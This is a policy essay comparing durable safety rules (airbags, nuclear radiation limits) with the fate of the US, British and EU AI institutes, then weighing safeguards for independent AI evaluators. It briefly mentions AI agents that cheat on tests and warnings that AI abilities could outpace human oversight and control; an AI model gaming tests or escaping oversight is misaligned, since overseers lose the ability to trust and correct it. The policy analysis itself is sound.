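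The airbag rule also entrenched a mistake. Few people wore seat belts when regulators designed the crash test, so the test required airbags strong enough to protect an unbelted adult man. Airbags that strong could kill a child. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. It attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to airbags in minor or moderate crashes. Most of the victims were passengers, and more than 90 per cent of those passengers were children and infants.

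The agency investigated each case, warned parents to put children in the back and in 1997 allowed gentler airbags. In 2008 there was only one confirmed death. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003, far more than they had killed, so repealing the rule would have been a mistake. But the children's deaths show why a durable rule needs someone to keep measuring its effects and someone with the power to amend it.

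### Nuclear power: when caution outlives its reasons

American nuclear power regulation is a harder test, because people disagree about whether its rules are a safeguard or a mistake that has lasted too long. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation from the civilian commission that the atomic scientists had fought for, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

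Much of the dispute is about ALARA, a principle that requires facilities to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, explains that it works alongside fixed dose limits. A plant already below the limit must still reduce exposure if it reasonably can. The principle is about 50 years old and countries around the world have adopted it.

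ALARA makes most sense if even the smallest dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. A common estimate is a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer for each sievert, a unit of dose. A plant might spend $1 million on shielding that spares 1,000 workers one thousandth of a sievert each, about a third of what Americans receive from natural sources in a year. On that estimate, the shielding prevents 0.05 deaths at a cost of $20 million per life, somewhat more than American agencies usually think worthwhile. If doses this small are harmless, the shielding prevents no deaths. Large studies of nuclear workers have found more cancer at higher doses, even among people whose exposure was fairly low, but they cannot rule out that very low doses are safe.

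Critics say that the NRC has kept demanding reductions of this kind without asking whether they are worth the money, and that slow, costly licensing has helped stop the country from building reactors. President Trump complained in a 2025 order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The critics add that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and that the air pollution killed people whom nobody counted as victims of nuclear regulation.

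Defenders point out that no member of the American public is known to have died of radiation from a commercial nuclear plant, and that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation. This good safety record cannot settle the dispute, because rules twice as strict as necessary would have produced the same one. A better argument is that France and South Korea also followed ALARA but built reactors much faster, so the principle alone cannot explain the American slowdown. High interest rates, weak growth in demand for electricity, cheap gas and badly managed construction all contributed.

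ALARA has also survived re-examination. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and published its reasons. But the agency was judging its own rules, and critics in both parties thought it gave too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power.

Congress partly agreed with them. It passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities in both houses, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act cut fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Trump's order of May 2025 went much further, requiring the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it.

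An executive order could start this process but not delete the rule. In July 2026 McDermott reported that the NRC was proposing to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which facilities would need stricter precautions as doses approached the limits. The limits would stay the same. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still in preparation.

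The first major reactor rule change that the NRC completed under the order was more modest. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), on 22 October the NRC allowed companies to support their applications with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes. Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the earlier reactor and their own that could affect safety. The NRC describes this as an additional way to show that a design is safe. The change shows that a regulator can drop some duplicated work without lowering its standards.

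Dropping ALARA raises a harder question under the *State Farm* decision, because there is a new president but the evidence on low doses has not changed much since 2021. The NRC may still have good reasons, such as a new judgement about costs, but it will have to state them and address the reasons it gave in 2021.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change would remove ambiguity and that he expected little difference at existing plants. The agency is relying partly on habits the industry formed during 50 years of ALARA to keep exposure down. Companies that build new reactors won't have those habits unless they hire people who do. If doses at the new plants gradually rise, a later administration could restore ALARA, but it too would have to complete a full rule-making and explain why.

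## What became of the AI institutes in Washington, London and Brussels

The bodies that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 to understand advanced AI are much younger than the rules on airbags or radiation, but some have already been tested by changes in political leadership. The US centre came under an administration that disliked its original purpose, and the British institute has worked under three prime ministers. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, has faced less political disruption and is the only one of the three with legal power over companies.

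| | US centre | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A Commerce Department decision | A ministerial decision | A Commission decision, with powers from the EU's AI Act |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and fine their makers |
| Budget | Up to $10 million for 2026 | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget |
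| Staff | Few, with no permanent head | The largest government team of its kind, by its own account | More than 125, by the Commission's count |
| First sponsor | President Biden | Rishi Sunak, a Conservative | Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission |
| Political change since | A hostile president in 2025 | Labour in 2024, then a new Labour leader in 2026 | A new commissioner in 2024, under the same president |
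| What survived | Voluntary testing | Staff, testing and, after an interruption, access | Its powers over AI models |

### The US centre loses its order and its name

The Commerce Department created the US centre in November 2023 at Biden's direction, just after he issued his executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report on the largest models. The department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. A completed rule would probably have been harder to undo, as the Reagan administration found when it tried to repeal the airbag rule.

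The centre survived because its legal basis did not depend on the order. Laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 gave its parent agency, NIST, duties on AI research and testing. But those laws do not mention the centre, so the department was free to reshape it. A House bill and a Senate bill have since each included a section on the centre.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes him as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The standards had been voluntary, so they had never legally limited anyone. The centre's new tasks still included voluntary agreements with companies and tests of whether AI could help with hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.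 They also included comparisons with foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

The list also included an instruction for the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which seems to leave little room for undemonstrated dangers such as AI escaping human control. In practice the limit has been less strict, and the centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on tests, a subject close to the AI safety community's main worry.

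### Ten million dollars or fifty-five

For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to instructions attached to the spending bill and quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) says that Congress gave the centre $55 million, but its own breakdown gives the centre's share as $10 million. A letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups that wanted more money for NIST also gives the $10 million figure.

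The centre's annual funding of up to $10 million is separate from a one-off $10 million investment in NIST's AI testing. That investment came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology, and began in July 2024, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*.

Even $10 million needed defending, because the White House had proposed deep cuts to civilian science. The House passed the spending bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. But the bill also paid for NASA, weather forecasting and much else, so few members can have voted with the centre in mind.

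### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being brought on board. Both accounts could be true, since people often start work before their paperwork is complete.

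The department gave no reason for changing its mind. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought it obvious that Burns had lost the job because of his link to Anthropic.

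A second reason may have been that some senior people in the White House had not heard about the appointment in advance, as one source told the Post. Officials who learn late about a sensitive choice may block it partly to assert their authority.

Officials were apparently willing to use Anthropic's technology but not to put a recent employee of the company in charge of testing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met officials at the White House the previous Friday, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was reportedly already using the company's most powerful model, Mythos Preview.

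The accounts of Burns's removal concern his former employer, whereas NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano two years earlier because of his beliefs. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable shares in Anthropic and moved for the job. Giving up the shares removed a financial conflict of interest, but not the suspicion that he belonged to the wrong side.

### A safer choice also leaves

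The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was not an Anthropic insider, yet he resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, but gives no reason for Fall's departure.

The centre had lost ground while Fall was in charge. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to measure advanced models' hacking abilities in secret. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the secret assessments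 may build on the centre's existing ones. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

A week later the Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the instruction. The officials feared that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker, but it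 is a weaker reason to publish nothing, since a short summary can state the level of danger without explaining how to misuse the model.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, protested against the instruction in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models, and asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish what it could (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

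### What kept going

Testing itself continued. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models, then lifted the restriction after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The centre did not publish the result, so this description is the company's own. One drawback of the halt is that companies can quote the verdicts they like and nobody outside can check them.

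The halt was also incomplete. NIST's web page for the centre, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after its newest name, lists an assessment of a Chinese model published on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Findings about Chinese models may be easier to publish than findings about American ones, though one assessment is weak evidence for that.

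The second renaming changed very little else. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the new page repeats the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in who directs the US centre could matter more. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report citing two anonymous former officials, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement is a poor way to secure attention or money, because instructions may leave no record and the next official can drop the arrangement without explanation.

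The centre still had no permanent head. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why it had stopped publishing. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, also pressed the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Bipartisan support had helped to keep the centre's budget but had not protected its directors or its right to publish, which the White House controlled.

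### Britain keeps its institute

The British institute began with a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Sunak recalled even the company heads being surprised by the pace of progress. The companies therefore helped persuade the government that it needed a body to examine their products, and they kept the right to decide whether to hand those products over.

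Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This made it hard to accuse the institute of censorship, the charge that had destroyed much American work on disinformation. It also moved the institute further from critics who want governments to deal with discrimination by AI systems.

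The institute's work changed less than its name. In late 2024 it had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic jointly with its American counterpart. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and for loss of control, the fear that most distinguishes the AI safety community from ordinary security experts.

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister by September 2026, also kept the institute. One of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a hearing in which Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

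*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. This is a form of entrenchment that doesn't require a law, because other testers would still have the institute's tools if a future government closed it.

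### Seventeen days without access

The institute's weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and this became a problem in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. Later that month Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

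The second time, at least, the choice was not Anthropic's alone. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

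The White House then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that companies could again share models with Britain before release, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted only 17 days from Politico's report, but that is long enough for a company to release a model that the institute has never seen. The episode showed that Britain's access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. A British law requiring access would give Britain more leverage over companies that want to sell there, but could not stop an American government from forbidding them to comply.

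The institute has also had trouble with accountability at home. In September 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament complained that it had waited almost two months for an answer to its July request for a meeting with the institute. It was then offered a date when members would be away. The delay was minor, but the institute needs support in Parliament because it has no statute of its own.

### The letter to the prime minister

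On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, and the government published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. In a passage Burnham read to a committee of senior MPs, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

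Burnham told the committee that humans had to stay in control of AI. He proposed four principles for Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. He also said the government had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

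This is close to how expert advice should work. The experts stated their uncertainty, the prime minister decided what to do about it, and the public could read the letter. But Burnham also said that his intervention drew on conversations with the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them had told him government needed to act. The institute's senior staff include former employees of those companies, and it gets much of its knowledge from testing their models. When the institute and the companies agree, the prime minister is therefore hearing opinions that are not fully independent. A check by people with other sources, such as the security services' own record of attacks, would be more useful to him than another meeting with a company.

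### Brussels has the powers

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and the EU's AI Act took effect that August. The European Parliament had passed the Act by 523 votes to 46. It gives the Commission, acting through the Office, a set of powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models that neither Washington nor London has:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
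- It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.
- It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more.

For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

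These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether it would use that power against a large American company while its members are trying to avoid a trade dispute with Washington.

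The Office had independent researchers lead the drafting of a code of practice, which turns the Act's general duties into practical steps that companies can follow to show that they comply. One of the researchers was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who fears that it could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse the code must still obey the Act, so the Office has more power over them than a voluntary agreement would give it.

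Hiring has been harder. EU institutions normally employ only citizens of member states, which rules out most of the British and American specialists who staff the other two bodies, and their pay scales cannot match those of AI companies. The Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Office still needs enough skilled staff of its own to judge whether the alert is justified.

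The Office has not faced a hostile government. It carried on after Thierry Breton, the commissioner who championed the Act, resigned in September 2024, but von der Leyen remained president of the Commission. Although a statute is hard to repeal, those who run it can still ask for delays. In the clearest sign of retreat, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, while keeping the duties on makers of general-purpose models.

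### The threshold that moved to California

One part of Biden's order is now law, though no longer federal law. The order required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a developer with 30,000 of them would have needed a little over three months:

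10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days

California legislators used the same threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Trump revoked the federal order four months later. But California adopted the threshold in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York also adopted it, in a law that Alex Bores sponsored and Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The EU uses a similar test with a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

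The threshold stayed in use after the duty first attached to it had ended. Biden's order required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators could borrow the threshold without copying the rest of the order because the number was precise, companies could calculate it in advance, and it spared small developers.

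The threshold can also become outdated as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. Regulators made a similar mistake when they designed airbags around drivers without seat belts. SB 53 reduces the danger by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

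Congress could still override the state laws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, an official at the White House's National Economic Council, has worked to persuade it to do so. But the president cannot repeal a state law by signing an order, the way he could with Biden's reporting duty.

### Statute, security or support in both parties?

A statute affects what an institute can do more than whether it survives. The British institute has no law of its own and has done well, and the US centre still exists without one. But the EU AI Office has statutory power to fine a company that refuses to hand over information, while the British institute can only repeat its request.

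Calling an institute's work "security" may help it keep its budget but make it less open. The label cannot explain why Labour kept the British institute in 2024, because the new name came seven months after the election. In the United States it probably helped testing continue, since even an administration that mocked AI safety wanted to know whether Mythos could break into banks. But the same concern about security gave intelligence officials a reason to take over part of the centre's work and stop it publishing, and gave the White House a reason to keep models from the British.

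Cross-party support fits the British case best. Three prime ministers from two parties backed the institute, and it kept its staff and purpose. But the American case suggests that the support also has to come from whoever controls the body day to day. Members of Congress from both parties valued the US centre, but the White House could still remove its director in four days.

Three cases are too few to settle the question. Each of the three explanations can be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations, and these bodies illustrate three at most. They also differ in other ways that could matter. The British institute has about eight times as much money as the American centre, and the British government had no feud with Anthropic. The EU AI Office has never answered to leaders who wanted to close it. A better test would come if a government hostile to AI regulation took power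 in Britain, or if a new Commission tried to repeal the Act.

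## Staffing rules and institutional designs that reduce the risks

Governments can choose how they hire, supervise and check the experts they employ. Most safeguards come from other fields, and few have had a fair test in AI policy.

| Safeguard | Main risk it addresses | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of who pays seconded staff | Hidden influence | Tested in experiments, with a discouraging result; a full US register is only proposed |
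| Recusal, divestment and waiting periods | Material capture | In long use, but rarely measured |
| Balanced advisory committees | Weak legitimacy, one-sided advice | In US law since 1972, with mixed results |
| Recruitment from several disciplines and funders | Correlated error | Supported by statistics; pooled funding for AI evaluators is only proposed |
| Assigned dissent | Groupthink | Tested in experiments |
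| Outside review | Correlated error, capture | Worked for ozone; at an early stage for AI |
| Duty to publish findings | Capture, suppression of bad news | Routine in nuclear inspection; voluntary for most AI testing |
| Separating assessors from decision-makers | Experts exceeding their mandate | In use for European food safety since 2002 |

### Disclosure of who pays

A public register could list each borrowed official's post, home employer, source of pay and dates of service. It would cost little, and would have let Senator Cruz check his guess about who carried out Biden's order on AI.

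Disclosure alone can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount their advice enough to make up for it. A minister who works with an adviser for a year has more chance to learn how much to discount that adviser's advice. Even so, disclosure works best when it triggers a further safeguard, such as excluding the adviser from a particular decision.

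Publishing names also exposes people to abuse of the kind Nina Jankowicz received. A register could list junior staff by post and employer only.

### Recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Recusal keeps officials out of decisions that affect a company they have ties to. Divestment means selling their shares in it. A waiting period temporarily bars new officials from handling a former employer's affairs, or departing officials from joining a company they oversaw.

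Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join. This supports waiting periods for people who leave government, although the study did not measure whether such periods work.

Rules of this kind are easy to write too narrowly. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that the standard cannot remove an evaluator's fear of not being invited back after a harsh report.

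Recruits bear most of the cost of these rules. American tax law lets officials postpone capital gains tax on shares they have to sell, but people who leave a company before their shares vest usually lose them. Long waiting periods also deter people who expect to return to industry. None of these rules deals with beliefs or loyalties. Collin Burns, for example, lost the government job even though he had given up his Anthropic shares.

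### Balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of American advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and opens most of their meetings and records to the public. But it applies to committees with outside members, not to an agency's own employees, so it would not cover the US centre's testers or a professor on loan as a full-time official.

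Courts have struggled to enforce the balance requirement. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by consumer advocates who wanted representation on a food-safety committee. One of the three judges thought the law gave courts no usable standard for deciding what counts as balanced.

An administration can also bring in industry-funded doubt in the name of balance. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees. He said this would make the committees more independent, but he did not bar scientists paid by industry. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020, partly because the EPA had not explained why it no longer considered such grants acceptable.

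A better rule would balance members' expertise and interests rather than their conclusions. For example, a committee on CFCs could benefit from a DuPont chemist who could check the calculations, but it did not need a member whose job was to deny them.

### Several disciplines and several funders

Recruiting experts from varied backgrounds makes them less likely to share the same errors. One expert whose mistakes are unrelated to the others' can add more information than dozens of similar experts. However, people from other fields need training and may disagree about methods.

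A testing team can also differ too much from the people it tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because auditors cannot check the work of a role they lack (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A team therefore needs people with the developers' skills as well as people who learned to judge evidence elsewhere.

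Funding from varied sources is harder to arrange. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then cut off funding to an evaluator it disliked, but the companies could still do so together unless a law made them pay.

### Assigned dissent and outside review

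Appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group, is the simplest defence against groupthink, but protecting people who already have doubts may help more. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups with a member who sincerely disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone was assigned to disagree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects dissent by letting employees file a formal "differing professional opinion", which managers have to answer.

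Outside review helps when nobody in the group has any doubts. For example, Robert Watson's panel on Donald Heath's ozone data rejected Heath's figure but found that the ozone loss was real, though smaller than he had claimed. The Covid-19 Inquiry found groupthink in Britain's pandemic planning and recommended "red teams" of critics from outside the civil service.

AI reviewers often lack what they need to do this well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that companies often give outside evaluators limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Higher levels would cost more and expose more secrets to outsiders.

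### A duty to publish

A duty to publish makes it harder for a company or government to suppress an unwelcome result, and it lets other experts find mistakes. The US centre had no such duty, so officials could tell it to stop publishing reports.

The main drawback is that a detailed report may help attackers or competitors. Nuclear regulators face the same problem and withhold details of how guards and barriers protect a plant. A law could require an AI institute to publish at least a short verdict on every model within, say, 60 days, unless a minister gave public reasons for delay. No government has yet tried this with AI.

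### Separating assessors from decision-makers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A "pure scientist" does research without regard to its uses. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions from decision-makers. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular policy, while an "honest broker" sets out the range of choices and what each would involve.

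Suppose a tester finds that a new AI model can help people make a pathogen. As an arbiter, the tester would report the finding. As an advocate, the tester would urge the minister to block the model. An honest broker would compare blocking the model, delaying it, limiting who can use it and releasing it, including the benefits each choice would give up.

Pielke thinks all four roles have a place in a democracy. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science. He also thinks honest brokers usually have to be groups, because one person rarely sees the full range of choices.

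Reich describes the US centre as something like an arbiter. It gave information to policymakers who might make rules. Its staff worried that the public would take its tests as a stamp of approval, and they kept repeating, "we are not a safety certification agency".

The EU has tried this separation on a larger scale in food safety. After the crisis over "mad cow" disease, it created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 to assess risks, while the Commission and national governments decide what to do about them. Politicians can then reject a policy without changing the scientific assessment. But separating the two jobs does not make the assessors independent. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, using its own broad definition, reported that 46 per cent of the authority's panel experts had financial conflicts of interest.

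Governments also shouldn't separate assessment from decision-making completely. In 1983 an influential report by the US National Research Council recommended keeping a clear conceptual distinction between the two but advised against putting them in different organisations. Assessors who never speak to decision-makers may answer questions that don't matter to the decision.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

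The NRC's resident inspector programme, which began in 1978, combines several of these safeguards. The NRC generally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The inspectors are government employees who work at the plant every day, and federal regulations require its owner to give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". According to an NRC job notice, they can start enforcement action with approval from their regional managers. The agency publishes their assessments every quarter.

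Inspectors have a special salary scale and can get extra pay for staying in the programme. When they move to another site, they may receive a one-time payment of 15, 20 or 30 per cent of annual pay, depending on the location, according to another NRC notice. Under rules described by the NRC (1998), inspectors who had served four years did not immediately lose their higher pay when they left.

**Rotation.** NRC inspectors may not stay at one plant for more than seven years. The limit used to be five. The NRC (1997) said the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but it was already planning to try seven. The longer limit gives inspectors more time to learn a plant and spares their families some moves. The agency's 2026 instructions also require inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year at another site "to enhance objectivity".

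To limit conflicts of interest, nuclear inspectors must tell managers about earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors, and the NRC (2022) discourages them from attending social activities with plant employees. Ethics rules also bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in listed nuclear companies. But the agency does not exclude people who have worked in the industry, and one USAJOBS notice for nuclear inspectors lists recent industry experience as preferred.

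It is hard to know how much the rotation rule achieves. When the NRC compared itself with other agencies that post staff to distant sites, it found that none of them was concerned about objectivity. The most similar agency, which oversees military nuclear facilities, had dropped its limits on how long inspectors could stay at one site because having to move was the main obstacle to recruiting and keeping them.

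Resident inspectors can also miss serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, although inspectors had lived nearby for years. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant delay an inspection shutdown partly to save its owner money. Rotating the inspectors could not have prevented that decision, because their superiors made it.

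### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

The embedded AI evaluators of 2026 resemble resident inspectors in where they work but not in their powers. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what such evaluators would need:

- independence from the companies, with no payment that depends on findings;
- several evaluating organisations with different viewpoints;
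- freedom to publish, subject only to limited redactions;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after bad news;
- the access that a company's own senior risk staff have.

More than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who fears catastrophe from AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who is best known for exposing bias in face recognition. The conditions therefore had some support from both main camps in the dispute over AI's harms.

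In practice, embedded assessment has so far fallen short of full independence. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessment pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, can request redactions and bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

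Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

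Giving auditors more access would create a risk of capture. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The NRC's limits on socialising and on time at one plant address this danger, and AI companies could copy them cheaply. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

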